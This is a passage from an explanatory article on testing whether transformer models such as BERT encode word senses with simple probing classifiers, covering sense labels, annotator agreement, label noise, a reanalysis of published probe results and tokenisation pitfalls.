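# Testing whether a transformer encodes word senses with simple classifiers, and what the accuracy shows

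## The experiment and the question it is meant to answer

Word sense probing is an experiment on a language model's internal workings. A researcher collects many sentences that contain an ambiguous word such as "bank", runs them through the model, and saves the vector (a list of numbers) that the model computes for that word in each sentence. The researcher then trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the vector alone which meaning the word has. If the probe predicts well on sentences it wasn't trained on, the vectors carry some information about meaning. It is less clear what else a good score shows, because that depends on how the researcher chose the sentences, labelled them, split them into training and test sets, and checked the result.

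Most of this work is on transformers, the type of neural network used in today's chatbots. Much of the probing literature is about BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018.

### Word senses

A word sense is one of the meanings that a dictionary or other inventory lists for a written word. In "She paid the cheque in at the bank", "bank" means a financial institution, and in "They pulled the canoe up onto the bank" it means the ground beside a river. Speakers today see no connection between the two, and linguists call a word with unrelated meanings a homonym. A polysemous word has related meanings, such as "chicken", which names an animal and also its meat. A word can be both. "Bank" is a homonym, but it also has two related meanings, the institution in "the bank raised its rates" and the building in "the bank has a leaking roof".

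Polysemy is much more common than homonymy. *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models* (2021) treats most words as polysemous to some degree, and notes that researchers had good results with homonyms early on but had studied polysemy far less. Telling river banks from savings banks is therefore a fairly easy test for a probe, and success on it is weak evidence that the probe can tell "school" the building from "school" the institution.

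Researchers take the labels for word meanings from a sense inventory, a fixed list of senses. For English this is usually WordNet, a large lexical database. Choosing the right sense for a word in its sentence is called word sense disambiguation, a long-standing task in language processing. *WiC is Not WSD* (Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues, 2026) formulates the task as choosing, from the candidate senses of a word $w$ in context $c$, the sense $s$ with the highest probability $P(s \mid w, c)$. The probing experiment uses the same task but replaces the context with a vector.

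### How one input vector becomes many

Older methods such as Word2vec gave each word one vector, whatever the sentence. Grindrod (2024) notes in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy* that a static vector contains no information about which meaning an ambiguous word has on a particular occasion.

A transformer begins in the same way. It splits the text into word pieces, which are whole words or fragments of words, and looks up each piece in a table that holds one learned vector per piece. These input vectors are layer 0. At this layer, "bank" has the same vector in both sentences above, even though one mentions a canoe and the other a cheque.

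The mixing starts in the next layer, through an operation called self-attention. From the vector $x_i$ at each position $i$, the model computes three further vectors by multiplying with learned matrices: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It then compares the query at "bank" with the key at every position $j$ available to it, and converts the results into weights that add up to 1:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

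where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The weighted sum $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$ goes, after a further multiplication, into the vector at "bank". If the weight on "canoe" is large, the vector at "bank" now contains something that the model computed from "canoe". A small network then transforms the vector at each position separately, which completes the layer. (Actual models run several such attention operations side by side.) The next layer repeats all this on vectors that already contain context, so "bank" can pick up from "canoe" what "canoe" picked up from "pulled". After the twelve layers of the standard BERT model, the two occurrences of "bank" have quite different vectors. The vector for one occurrence at a given layer is a contextual embedding.

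Layer 0 therefore cannot separate senses when the written form is the same, because a classifier that receives the same vector twice must give the same label twice. Two other differences could give a probe a little help if they happened to correlate with sense in the data. "Bank" and "banks" may have separate rows in the embedding table, and some models, including BERT, add a vector for the word's position in the text. Neither carries information from other words.

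BERT attends to the words on both sides of a word, while GPT-style models, which generate text from left to right, attend only to the word itself and what came before it. In "The bank was muddy", a GPT-style model computes its vector for "bank" from "The bank" alone, so no probe can find the river sense in that vector.

On one measure, a great deal of a word's final vector comes from context. *Is Word Sense Disambiguation Dead in the LLM Era?* (Navigli, 2026) reports a 2019 result by Ethayarajh that, on average, a single fixed vector per word accounts for less than 5% of the variation among that word's BERT vectors. Navigli takes this as a strong indication that the vectors encode fine-grained sense. That inference seems hasty, because context also includes topic, grammar and style, and any of these could produce the variation. *Shades of meaning* (2023) interprets a similar finding more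 carefully. It reports that the vectors of ambiguous words spread more widely than those of unambiguous ones, but acknowledges that the spread does not necessarily follow meaning. Testing whether it does requires examples labelled by sense.

### The five steps

The experiment itself is short.

1. Collect occurrences of the word in sentences.
2. Label each occurrence with its sense, from a fixed inventory.
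3. Run the sentences through the model and extract the vector for the word at a chosen layer. The model is frozen, meaning that its weights do not change at any point in the experiment.
4. Train a classifier on some of the vectors and their labels.
5. Test it on the occurrences held out from training, and compare its predictions with the labels.

In the notation of *Probing Classifiers* (2021), $f_l(x)$ is the vector that model $f$ computes at layer $l$ for input $x$, and $z$ is the property of interest, here the word's sense. The probe $g$ maps $f_l(x)$ to $z$. The paper traces probing to work in 2015, when researchers tested static word vectors for grammatical and semantic properties.

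The classifier in step 4 is deliberately simple. A powerful classifier might work out the sense itself from information in the vector that doesn't directly encode it. If a simple classifier succeeds, the reasoning goes, the model must already have largely worked out the sense. *LMMS Reloaded* (2021) identifies this as the assumption behind probing. Linear classifiers are common. *Probing Context Localization of Polysemous Words in Pre-trained Language Model Sub-Layers* (2024), for instance, uses logistic regression and a linear support vector machine on vectors from inside each of BERT's twelve layers. Another choice is Gaussian naive Bayes, which treats the vector's coordinates as independent and normally distributed within each sense.

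### An invented example

Suppose a researcher has 200 sentences with "bank", 140 financial and 60 river. The example is invented, and so are its results. Each vector has 768 numbers, as in the standard BERT model. The researcher trains a Gaussian naive Bayes classifier on 160 sentences (112 financial, 48 river) and tests it on the other 40, with these results:

| Sense | Test sentences | Correct | Accuracy |
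|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 28 | 27 | 96.4% |
| River | 12 | 9 | 75.0% |
| Both | 40 | 36 | 90.0% |

The probe is 90% accurate. The majority baseline, a rule that ignores the vectors and always predicts "financial", gets 28 of the 40 right, or 70%. Compared with this baseline, the probe reduces the errors from twelve to four.

Three of those four errors fall on the rarer sense, which plain accuracy hides, since financial sentences make up most of the test. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on each sense separately:

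$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{27}{28} + \frac{9}{12}\right) = 85.7\%$$

The always-financial rule scores 50% on this measure because it gets every financial sentence right and every river sentence wrong. The balanced figure reflects performance on the river sense better, but it is less stable because the twelve river sentences carry half the weight. One more river error would lower it by about four points.

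### Three claims that a high score might support

The weakest claim is that the sense is decodable, meaning that a stated kind of classifier, trained on a stated amount of data, can predict it from the vectors. The 90% accuracy is direct evidence for this claim, provided that the test was fair and the classifier did not rely on something else that correlates with sense. Navigli's survey includes real results of this kind, such as a 2019 finding by Wiedemann and colleagues that linear classifiers on BERT vectors can separate the senses of many words.

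A stronger claim is that the vectors are organised by sense, so that vectors for river banks lie near each other and away from those for savings banks. Decodability doesn't imply this, though people often infer it, perhaps because they picture two clouds of points with a line between them. That picture can be badly wrong in 768 dimensions. Suppose that in the invented example only one coordinate depends on sense. Within each sense, all 768 coordinates vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and on that one coordinate the averages of the two senses lie 2.56 apart. A classifier that puts its cut halfway between these averages is right 90% of the time. Yet the average squared distance between two vectors is $2 \times 768 = 1536$ if they share a sense and $1536 + 2.56^2 \approx 1543$ if they don't. These squared distances have a standard deviation of about 78, so the difference of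 7 is practically invisible, and the space is not organised by sense in any useful way.

Evidence for organisation therefore has to come from the distances between vectors, or from clusters that appear without labels. *RAW-C* (2021) compares pairs of sentences such as "He saw the furry bat" and "He saw the wooden bat", and measures the cosine distance between the two vectors for "bat", which is based on the angle between them. In both BERT and an older model, ELMo, the distances differed between same-sense and different-sense pairs, but barely differed between homonyms and polysemous words. So the vectors are somewhat organised by sense, though apparently not much by how closely the senses are related.

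The strongest of the three claims is that the model uses the sense, meaning that the information in the vector affects the model's output. Neither accuracy nor distance can establish this, because a network may carry information that its later layers never use, and a probe will still find it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls the difference between available information and causal use well established. To show use, a researcher has to change the vectors and see whether the output changes.

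Work on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent concepts as directions in vector space, makes a similar division. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes three versions of the hypothesis from Park and colleagues: pairs of examples that differ only in the concept share a common subspace, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change it. Park and colleagues showed that the three fit together under a suitable way of measuring angles and lengths. Lee and colleagues stress that this result covers only a model's last layer, whereas most sense probing looks at earlier layers. In those layers, each of the three claims needs its own evidence, and decoding a sense with a probe is not enough to show that the model uses it.

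### Why not just ask the model?

Current models are very good at disambiguation when asked directly, and the improvement is recent. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?*, Meconi, Stirpe and colleagues (2025) gave models a sentence and a list of WordNet definitions to choose from. GPT-4o scored 83.2, level with the best specialised system tested (83.0). On a sample of 400 items, a human expert scored 91.25 and GPT-4o scored 82.5. On a set of especially hard cases, GPT-4o scored only 45.6. When the models could explain the word freely, an expert judged up to 98% of the explanations good.

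A year later, *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) reported 95.6% for GPT-5.5, 95.2% for Claude Fable 5 and 94.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Always choosing the most frequent sense gives 61.6%. Some of that gain comes from better labels. GPT-5.5 scores 91.8% on nearly the same items with the labels that Meconi and colleagues used, and 3.8 points more after lexicographers corrected labels that conflicted with models' answers. With coarser senses, closer to the two-way choice for "bank", the three models reach 98.6 to 98.7%. Zhou and colleagues' best result with an open model was 97.0%, on the coarse senses of 20 words. All these multiple-choice scores depend on giving the model the candidate senses. Navigli points to translation as a remaining weakness, since GPT-4 found a suitable translation for only about 70% of the ambiguous words in a test built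 around them.

Correct answers don't show where or how a model represents the sense. Suppose a left-to-right model receives the canoe sentence followed by two definitions of "bank". Its vector at "bank" might already encode the river sense by some middle layer. Or that vector might not distinguish the two senses, and the vectors for the definitions, which come later in the text, might draw on "canoe" directly. The model would give the same answer in both cases, but a probe at "bank" could succeed in the first and fail in the second. Probes can also succeed when the model answers incorrectly. *What do your logits know?* describes a finding in which probes recovered the correct answer from a model's internal vectors although its output was wrong.

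## Choosing the words and labelling their senses

The invented sentences with "bank" came already labelled. In a real experiment, a person or a procedure has to assign the labels, and the probe's accuracy is how often it agrees with them. If the labels record the topic of a document or one annotator's habits, the accuracy measures how well the probe predicts those, even if the researcher reports it as accuracy on word senses.

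### Which words to test

WordNet lists a word's senses without recording how closely they are related, so researchers can't use it to look up which words are homonyms. In *Contextualized Word Embeddings Encode Aspects of Human-Like Word Sense Knowledge*, Nair, Srinivasan and Meylan (2020) had to classify the pairs of senses themselves to compare homonyms with polysemous words.

Most words also have too little data to test. In SemCor, the standard English corpus with sense labels, Nair and colleagues found that 79% of words occur in only one sense. They trained logistic regression probes on BERT vectors for 401 of the remaining words, leaving out every sense with fewer than ten occurrences. The average F1 score was 0.757, against 0.441 for always choosing the most frequent sense. (F1 combines the share of the probe's predictions of a sense that are correct with the share of that sense's occurrences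 that the probe finds.) The threshold is sensible, since three examples are too few to train a probe, but it limits the result to common senses.

### Where the labels come from

SemCor consists of 352 documents from the Brown Corpus, a collection of American texts from the 1960s. According to *A Short Survey on Sense-Annotated Corpora* (2018), it contains about 226,000 hand-made WordNet labels. A "sense" here is any meaning that WordNet's lexicographers chose to list separately, and they often made fine distinctions. Philippov and colleagues note that "week" has one sense for any seven days in a row and another for seven days starting on a Sunday. Even "however" has separate senses for concession and contrast. WordNet also lacks some ordinary meanings. Hauer and Kondrak, in *WiC = TSV = WSD* (2021), found no sense for "breach" when a whale does it, or for the "spotter" who talks to a racing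 driver by radio. In such cases, an annotator has to pick a wrong sense or skip the word.

Dictionaries are another source. One version of the Oxford Dictionary of English that researchers use has about 785,000 example sentences for 79,004 senses. The lexicographers put each sentence under the sense it illustrates, so the sentences are already labelled. But the sense is often less obvious in ordinary sentences than in a good dictionary example.

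A third option is to give up the fine distinctions. In *Analysis and Evaluation of Language Models for Word Sense Disambiguation*, Loureiro, Pilehvar and colleagues (2021) used Wikipedia's hyperlinks to build CoarseWSD-20, a set of 20 nouns with two to five senses each. An editor who links "bank" to the article on river banks has in effect labelled that occurrence. Two experts chose the words and removed senses that people could not easily tell apart, so high scores on this set partly reflect its design. Some words also have one sense that is far more frequent than the others. The test data for "bank" have 433 financial sentences and 22 river ones, so always answering "financial" gets 95.2%. On this word, a linear classifier on static word vectors and a nearest-neighbour classifier on BERT vectors differed little in accuracy (98.0% and 99.6%) but much more in macro-F1, which gives both senses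 equal weight (79.5 and 95.5).

The coarse senses in OntoNotes, a large corpus with several kinds of annotation, have a different origin. Linguists grouped WordNet senses, then had two people label 50 sentences using the groups (Hovy, Marcus and colleagues, 2006, *OntoNotes*). If the two agreed on fewer than 90%, the linguists revised the groups. A sense in OntoNotes is thus roughly a distinction that two annotators can reproduce. Some of the groups are unexpected. For "drive", the sentences "He drives me mad" and "drive a nail" share the sense of forcing something into a position or stance, so a probe that separated them would be scored as less accurate.

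Researchers can also label their own sentences. This is quick for a homonym, and 200 sentences with "bank" take an afternoon at most. Awkward cases, such as "blood bank" or a bank of switches, need a rule in advance. It also helps to have more than one annotator and to allow the answer "none of these". Philippov and colleagues had three lexicographers label 363 difficult items independently, without showing them the existing labels, and kept an item if at least two chose the same sense. That removed 56 items, 27 because at least two lexicographers could not answer and 29 because all three disagreed.

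The two remaining sources replace sense with something easier to obtain. One is part of speech. Loureiro and colleagues note that software can tell the noun in "read a book" from the verb in "book a table" with more than 97% accuracy, so it can label millions of sentences with almost no human effort. But these labels record grammar, so they can't separate the two meanings of "bank" in the running example, which are both nouns. Nair and colleagues compared senses only within a part of speech because BERT's vectors contain so much information about syntax that separating nouns from verbs would have been too easy a test.

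The other stand-in is the topic of the source document. In *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation*, Marques, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) describe software based on "bridge forms", written words that recur in several subject areas with a different sense in each. For "bank", the subject areas are the Wikipedia categories "Banking" and "Rivers". The software downloads the introductions of articles in each category and its direct subcategories, finds the first "bank" in each introduction, and saves its vector at every layer. Nobody reads the sentences to check the sense, so if the introduction to an article about a river mentions that the World Bank paid for a dam, that "bank" is labelled as a river bank. Marques and colleagues acknowledge that the software can't detect such cases, and the manual reports no results that would show how common they are.

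When a word's occurrences are labelled by article topic, the labels come from outside the model and the written form stays the same, so any separation between the two groups must come from context. But topic is itself part of the context. The word "large" might well have different vectors in articles about rivers and articles about banking, although nobody would say that it has a different sense in each. Topic labels are fine for finding candidate sentences with little effort, but they can't show that a probe found sense rather than topic, because the two almost always coincide in data labelled this way.

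### How well people agree

If two annotators often disagree about a label, a probe has no clear target. Raw agreement can be misleading when one sense dominates, though. Suppose that two people each label 140 of the 200 invented sentences "financial" at random. They will still agree on about $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. If the two agree on 190 of the 200 sentences, $\kappa = (0.95 - 0.58)/(1 - 0.58) = 0.88$. Fleiss's kappa does the same job for three or more annotators.

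*Number or Nuance*, by Brown, Rood and Palmer, has the cleanest comparison of fine and coarse senses. Pairs of annotators labelled the same sentences, about 70 for each of 40 verbs, with WordNet senses and with OntoNotes senses. The table shows the results alongside those for the 363 difficult items.

| Material | Measure | Fine senses | Coarse senses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 verbs (Brown and colleagues) | Two annotators agree | 56% | 91% |
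| 363 difficult items (Philippov and colleagues) | Three annotators agree | 35.5% | 63.1% |
| The same 363 items | Fleiss's kappa | 0.537 | 0.740 |

Neither row is typical. The 91% is high partly because the OntoNotes linguists had revised their sense groups until annotators agreed. The 363 items were included because most versions of GPT-5.5 gave answers that didn't match their labels, so agreement on them is lower than it would be on ordinary text. For the coarse column, Philippov and colleagues regraded the existing answers, counting two fine senses as the same if they fell into one coarse group. Having fewer options makes chance agreement more likely, but kappa still rises from 0.43 to 0.60 under a stricter correction for chance. For more ordinary text, Brown and colleagues cite a 2007 competition in which agreement with WordNet senses was 72% on verbs and 86% on nouns, and agreement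 with coarse senses was 93.8% on largely the same texts.

Brown and colleagues tested whether annotators disagree because WordNet offers too many senses or because the senses are too similar. They gave some annotators all of a verb's WordNet senses, 14.6 on average, and others only those that belong to a single coarse sense, 5.6 on average. Agreement was 59% with the long list and 53% with the short one, which is not a significant difference. Shortening the list didn't help because the remaining senses were still hard to tell apart. In a regression that held the number of senses constant, coarse senses raised agreement by about 16 points.

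A probe's score therefore has to be compared with human performance on the same labels. Loureiro and colleagues cite estimates of human performance of about 80% for fine WordNet senses and 90% for coarse ones. In their own set, people reached 98% on "bank" but only 86% on "club", where a nightclub and an association can be hard to distinguish in a sentence like "she was discovered in a club by the record producer". A score of 80% would therefore be quite good for "club" but poor for "bank".

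High agreement doesn't guarantee correct labels, because two annotators who have read the same vague instruction can make the same mistake. In *OntoNotes*, a later paper on the same corpus, Yu, Wu and Hovy (2008) searched for such mistakes by using an automatic disambiguation system to pick out suspicious cases where the annotators had agreed.

### What wrong labels do to the score

Suppose that a probe's true accuracy on a two-way choice is $a$, and that a share $e$ of the test labels is wrong at random. The measured accuracy is then

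$$m = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

The first term covers sentences where both the probe and the label are right. The second covers those where both are wrong, which count as successes because there are only two possible answers, so the wrong answers match. A perfect probe has $a = 1$ and scores $1 - e$, so with 10% of the labels wrong it scores 90%.

That happens to be the score of the invented probe. Its 36 out of 40 is what a perfect probe would get if four of the test labels were wrong. Solving the formula for $a$ gives

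$$a = \frac{m - e}{1 - 2e}$$

so if 5% of the labels were wrong, a measured 90% would correspond to a true accuracy of about 94.4%. With 40 test sentences it is better to reread the sentences than to trust this correction. But rereading only the probe's four errors would be unfair in its own way, because every label changed there raises the score. Some of the 36 successes need checking too.

With more than two senses, the second term shrinks because a wrong prediction may not match a wrong label. When one sense is rare, label errors lower balanced accuracy more than plain accuracy. If 10% of the labels flip in the invented test set, then on average 1.2 river sentences become "financial" and 2.8 financial sentences become "river". About a fifth of the sentences labelled "river" are then financial. A perfect probe would score 79.4% on sentences labelled "river" and 95.5% on those labelled "financial",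 for a balanced accuracy of 87.4%.

Random errors in the training labels do less harm. A nearest-centroid classifier, for example, assigns a vector to the sense with the closest average. Suppose two senses have equally many examples and true averages $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. Randomly flipping a share $e < 1/2$ of the labels mixes some of each sense into the other's average, and the expected difference between the averages becomes $(1 - 2e)(\mu_1 - \mu_2)$. The averages move closer together, but their midpoint and the direction between them stay the same, so the boundary does too. The classifier needs more data to find it reliably.

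Random labelling errors lower a good probe's score, but systematic ones can raise it above the probe's true accuracy. Suppose a hurried annotator of the invented sentences marks "bank" as "river" wherever the word "river" appears nearby, including in "She opened an account at the bank on River Street". The same mistake is then in both the training and the test labels, so a probe can learn it and be marked correct for repeating it. Readers can't tell from the score alone that this has happened.

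SemCor seems to have errors of this kind. Philippov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 relabel the whole corpus, and the new labels differed from the old on 21.3% of occurrences, and on 29.9% for verbs. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, differed from the old labels on 21.9%, with nearly the same pattern across parts of speech. These are rates of disagreement, not error rates. However, WordNet lists a word's senses roughly by frequency, and the share of labels that name the first sense fell from 73.7% to 68.1% after relabelling, so the original annotators seem to have chosen the first sense too readily.

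The best evidence that a classifier learns this preference for the first sense comes from retraining. Philippov and colleagues retrained three older disambiguation systems on the GPT-5.5 labels, changing nothing else, and tested them on sets that people had labelled years earlier. Accuracy rose by 11.7 to 17.6 points where the right answer was not the first sense, and fell by 0.5 to 3.3 points where it was. The systems had evidently learned the preference from the old labels. A probe trained and tested on SemCor would learn it too, which would raise its measured accuracy.

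### Circular labels

If the sense labels are derived from the vectors themselves, a probe's high accuracy is not evidence that the vectors encode sense. For example, a researcher without labels might run k-means clustering on the 200 vectors for "bank", call the two clusters senses, and train a probe to predict them. K-means assigns each vector to the nearer of two averages, as a nearest-centroid classifier does, so the probe will score close to 100% whether the clusters follow sense, topic or sentence length. It would score nearly as high if the vectors had no distinct groups and k-means had simply split them in two. Clustering is a reasonable way to look for structure, but showing that the structure relates to sense requires labels from another source.

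Using the tested model to label the senses makes the test circular. If a researcher uses a model to label the sense of each "bank" and then probes the same model's vectors, the accuracy shows how well the vectors predict the model's labels. That may be worth knowing, but it doesn't show how well they predict the correct senses. Where the model misreads a sentence, the vector may reflect the same misreading, and the probe's prediction then counts as correct because it matches the wrong label.

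Labels from a different model are less of a problem, and they are now cheap. Relabelling SemCor cost Philippov and colleagues $866 with GPT-5.5 and $155 with Gemma. Different models may still share biases from similar training data, so a sample needs checking by hand. The choice of items to check also affects the result. In the same project, the lexicographers reviewed only test items on which GPT-5.5's answer differed from the existing label, so every correction moved the answer key towards a sense that at least one version of the model had chosen. The corrections changed 190 of GPT-5.5's answers from wrong to right and 5 from right to wrong. Most of that gain is probably real, since the lexicographers could not see which sense the model had chosen, and models from other companies gained about as much. Reviewing a random sample of the remaining items would have tested this better.

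### One method, two sets of labels

The effect of the choice of labels is easiest to see when the method stays the same. Teglia, Tedeschi and Navigli (2025), in *How Much Do Encoder Models Know About Word Senses?*, ran the same experiment on SemCor and on the Oxford dictionary's example sentences. They removed words with a single sense and senses with fewer than $K$ examples, with $K$ set to 5 and then to 10. They used 80% of each dataset for training and 20% for testing. They don't report how they chose the split, which matters if sentences from one document can end up in both sets.

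Their classifier is the nearest-centroid kind. For each sense with $N$ training examples and vectors $e_1, \dots, e_N$, they computed the average

$$c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i$$

They compared the vector for each test occurrence with the average vector for each of that word's senses in the same part of speech, and chose the sense with the highest cosine similarity. They repeated this at each of the twelve layers of models from four families: BERT, in versions with and without capital letters, and its successors RoBERTa, ELECTRA and DeBERTa-v3. BERT and RoBERTa learn by filling in hidden words, while ELECTRA and DeBERTa-v3 learn to spot words that another network has swapped in. The table gives the F1 scores for $K = 5$, with the best layer in brackets.

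| Model | Oxford, layer 1 | Oxford, best | Oxford, layer 12 | SemCor, layer 1 | SemCor, best | SemCor, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, uncased | 71.3 | 88.7 (11) | 88.6 | 46.7 | 69.2 (10) | 67.9 |
| BERT, cased | 65.5 | 88.1 (11) | 87.5 | 41.8 | 69.7 (10) | 68.1 |
| RoBERTa | 69.9 | 87.7 (11) | 86.5 | 49.1 | 69.7 (10) | 65.6 |
| ELECTRA | 69.3 | 86.6 (5) | 82.2 | 48.2 | 70.2 (9) | 67.0 |
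| DeBERTa-v3 | 72.8 | 90.5 (7) | 75.9 | 49.0 | 71.1 (7, 8) | 55.2 |

DeBERTa-v3 did best on both datasets. Its scores peaked in the middle layers and fell by about 15 points by the last one. Raising $K$ to 10 changed its peaks only slightly, to 91.4 and 71.5. Teglia and colleagues also trained a full disambiguation system on top of layer 7, which matched the twelve-layer version at 79.5 F1 in about 60% of the training time.

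Scores differ more between the datasets than between any two models. The same vectors and classifier score about 90 with one set of labels and about 70 with the other. Teglia and colleagues looked for the cause of this gap in three places.

They first considered granularity, and concluded that it was not the cause because words have a similar number of senses on average in the Oxford data (2.93) and SemCor (2.82). This conclusion seems too quick. Counting senses does not measure how similar they are, and similarity made the difference in the annotation experiments above. Two datasets can both have three senses per word, even if one has easy distinctions and the other has very fine ones.

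SemCor has many examples of common senses and few of rare ones, which could make the averages for rare senses unreliable, so they repeated the experiment with five examples per sense in both datasets. At layer 7, DeBERTa-v3 still scored higher on the Oxford data (88.1) than on SemCor (70.8).

Finally, they measured how alike the examples are by calculating the average cosine similarity (times 100) between occurrences of a word in the same sense, and between occurrences in different senses. At layer 7 of DeBERTa-v3, these averages were 69 and 18 in the Oxford data, but 61 and 48 in SemCor. They say this is because dictionary examples of one sense resemble each other and differ clearly from those of other senses, while SemCor's sentences are messier. They add that the dictionary's examples may be less varied and realistic than real text.

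This is plausible, and it probably accounts for some of the gap. But their figures for layer 1 don't fit it well:

| Similarity at layer 1 | Oxford | SemCor |
|---|---|---|
| Same sense | 83.4 | 83.4 |
| Different senses | 26.1 | 80.3 |

At layer 1 the model has mixed in context only once, so occurrences of the same written word should still be much alike whatever their sense. This is true in SemCor, where similarity is 83 for occurrences with the same sense and 80 for those with different senses. In the Oxford data, similarity between different senses is only 26, well below the lowest SemCor figure at any layer, which is 44. Clearer contexts are very unlikely to cause such a large difference after one round of mixing, especially since occurrences with the same sense are exactly as similar in both datasets.

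F1 scores are also higher on the Oxford data, by 21 to 25 points at layer 1, depending on the model, and by 16 to 20 points at the best layers. So the whole gap is already present at layer 1, before the models have done most of their processing of context.

Something other than meaning may therefore separate the Oxford senses. They may differ in surface form, for instance if the examples of one sense mostly have "banks" and those of another "bank", or if one sense takes a capital letter. There may also be a data-handling problem, such as a grouping error that puts occurrences of different words under one entry. The published figures aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. Running the classifiers at layer 0, where only written form and position can differ, would help. Marques and colleagues include that check in their toolkit.

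Label errors could also lower the accuracy on SemCor. If around 21% of its labels are wrong, even a perfect classifier would lose many points. Dictionary examples were presumably chosen to illustrate a particular sense, so their labels are probably more reliable. An accurate measure of the sense information in these vectors probably lies between the 71 on SemCor and the 90 on dictionary examples, but it's hard to say where.

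### Same meaning or different meaning

Some researchers avoid sense inventories by using the Word-in-Context (WiC) task, in which a person or model sees two sentences containing the same word and decides whether it has the same meaning in both. In *WiC = TSV = WSD*, Hauer and Kondrak argued that this task and ordinary disambiguation reduce to each other if every difference in meaning corresponds to a difference in sense. On that assumption, anyone who can choose the word's sense in each sentence can do the WiC task by comparing the two choices.

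In practice the two tasks give different results, because WiC doesn't specify how different two uses must be to count as different senses. For example, it's unclear whether "club" means the same in a sentence about a sports club and one about a committee. Zhou and colleagues tested six open models on both tasks with the 20 words of CoarseWSD-20. When the models reasoned before answering and were given the list of senses, they averaged 92.7% at choosing a sense and 84.9% at comparing two sentences. Without the list, the comparison score fell to 78.5%.

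Zhou and colleagues take the gap between 92.7% and 84.9% as a sign that comparing meanings adds a difficulty of its own. But part of the gap follows from errors in choosing each sense. A comparison depends on two choices, and for a word with two senses it is right when both choices are right or both are wrong. A model that chooses correctly with probability 0.927 each time would therefore get only $0.927^2 + 0.073^2 = 86.5\%$ of comparisons right. Their follow-up supports this. They had the models choose a sense for each sentence separately, then checked whether the choices matched, and the average across the six models was 89.1%. Most of the improvement over 84.9% comes from the smallest Mistral model, which went from 61.5% to 82.3%. Two of the three largest models did no better than before.

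The models labelled too many pairs "different". With the sense list and reasoning, they correctly labelled 95.4% of the different-meaning pairs but only 73.8% of the same-meaning pairs. On a separate set based on fine WordNet senses, annotators reviewed 140 answers that did not match the answer key and judged the model correct in 76. They found that the model had made too fine a distinction in 31 cases and too coarse a one in 14. A low WiC score can therefore mean that the model and the answer key separate senses differently, even if the model interpreted both sentences correctly.

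Labelling pairs of occurrences as having the same or different senses creates a further problem for linear probes, even when the senses are clearly distinct. If we code the financial sense of "bank" as $-1$ and the river sense as $+1$, two occurrences have the same sense when the product of their codes is $+1$. No weighted sum of the two codes can reproduce that product. A linear probe that receives both vectors side by side can therefore classify at most three of the four sense combinations correctly, even if each vector encodes the sense perfectly.

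The usual alternative is to count two occurrences of a word as having the same sense when their vectors are close enough. This tests whether the vectors are grouped by sense, rather than whether a classifier can recover the sense from them. In the earlier example with 768 coordinates, a classifier trained on sense labels was right 90% of the time. On an even mix of same-sense and different-sense pairs, a distance threshold would be right only about 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

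## Extracting the vectors and fitting the classifier

Several choices in extracting vectors for the 200 labelled sentences and fitting a classifier to them can change the score a good deal, and a few change what the score means.

### Finding the word

A transformer computes one vector per word piece, so the researcher needs the position of the piece that corresponds to "bank". Counting words doesn't work, because the tokeniser (the program that splits text into pieces) breaks some words up and may add markers at the start and end. Searching the list of pieces for "bank" is also unreliable, because, as Marques and colleagues point out, some tokenisers represent the same word differently depending on where it appears. A "bank" after a space and a "bank" straight after an opening quotation mark can be separate vocabulary entries with separate vectors at layer 0, so a search for one misses the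 other.

Their toolkit uses character positions instead. The tokeniser records which characters of the original text each piece covers, and the toolkit picks the piece whose range contains the first letter of "bank". If the word lies beyond the model's length limit (512 pieces for BERT), the toolkit drops the occurrence rather than save a vector from the wrong place. A quick way to check any such procedure is to print the piece it found for each sentence and read the list.

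### Words split into several pieces

"Bank" is common enough to have its own piece in the usual English vocabularies, but many rarer words are split into several pieces. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, a left-to-right model from Meta, splits "corkscrew" into "c", "orks" and "crew". A probe needs one vector per occurrence of a word, so the researcher has to combine the three vectors or choose one.

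When a BERT-style model splits a word into pieces, the usual approach is to average the pieces' vectors. Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel (2024), in *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content*, compared a plain average, an average weighted by the length of the pieces, and the longest piece alone. They took each word's vectors from ten sentences and checked how well the similarity between two words' vectors matched a similarity score derived from WordNet. For pairs of split nouns with only one sense, BERT's rank correlation was 0.43 with the plain average, 0.40 with the weighted average and 0.26 with the longest piece. Pairs of unsplit nouns with one sense reached 0.49. But among nouns with several senses, split pairs did slightly better than unsplit ones (0.41 against 0.38). These results concern similarity between different words, so they support averaging in a sense probe only indirectly.

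Garí Soler and colleagues also found that two split words generally have more similar vectors than two unsplit words, although the WordNet scores show no such difference. This could distort a sense probe's accuracy when a word's forms split differently. BERT's tokeniser splits "multiply" into two pieces and "multiplying" into three, so if one sense appeared more often in the longer form, a classifier could tell the senses apart by the splitting instead of the meaning. Using a single form of the word avoids the problem.

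In a left-to-right model, the natural choice is the vector at a word's last piece, because the model hasn't processed the whole word before then. The toolkit from Marques and colleagues uses the piece containing the first letter. This is fine for "bank", but for "corkscrew" it would give the vector at "c", which the model computes before it processes the rest of the word.

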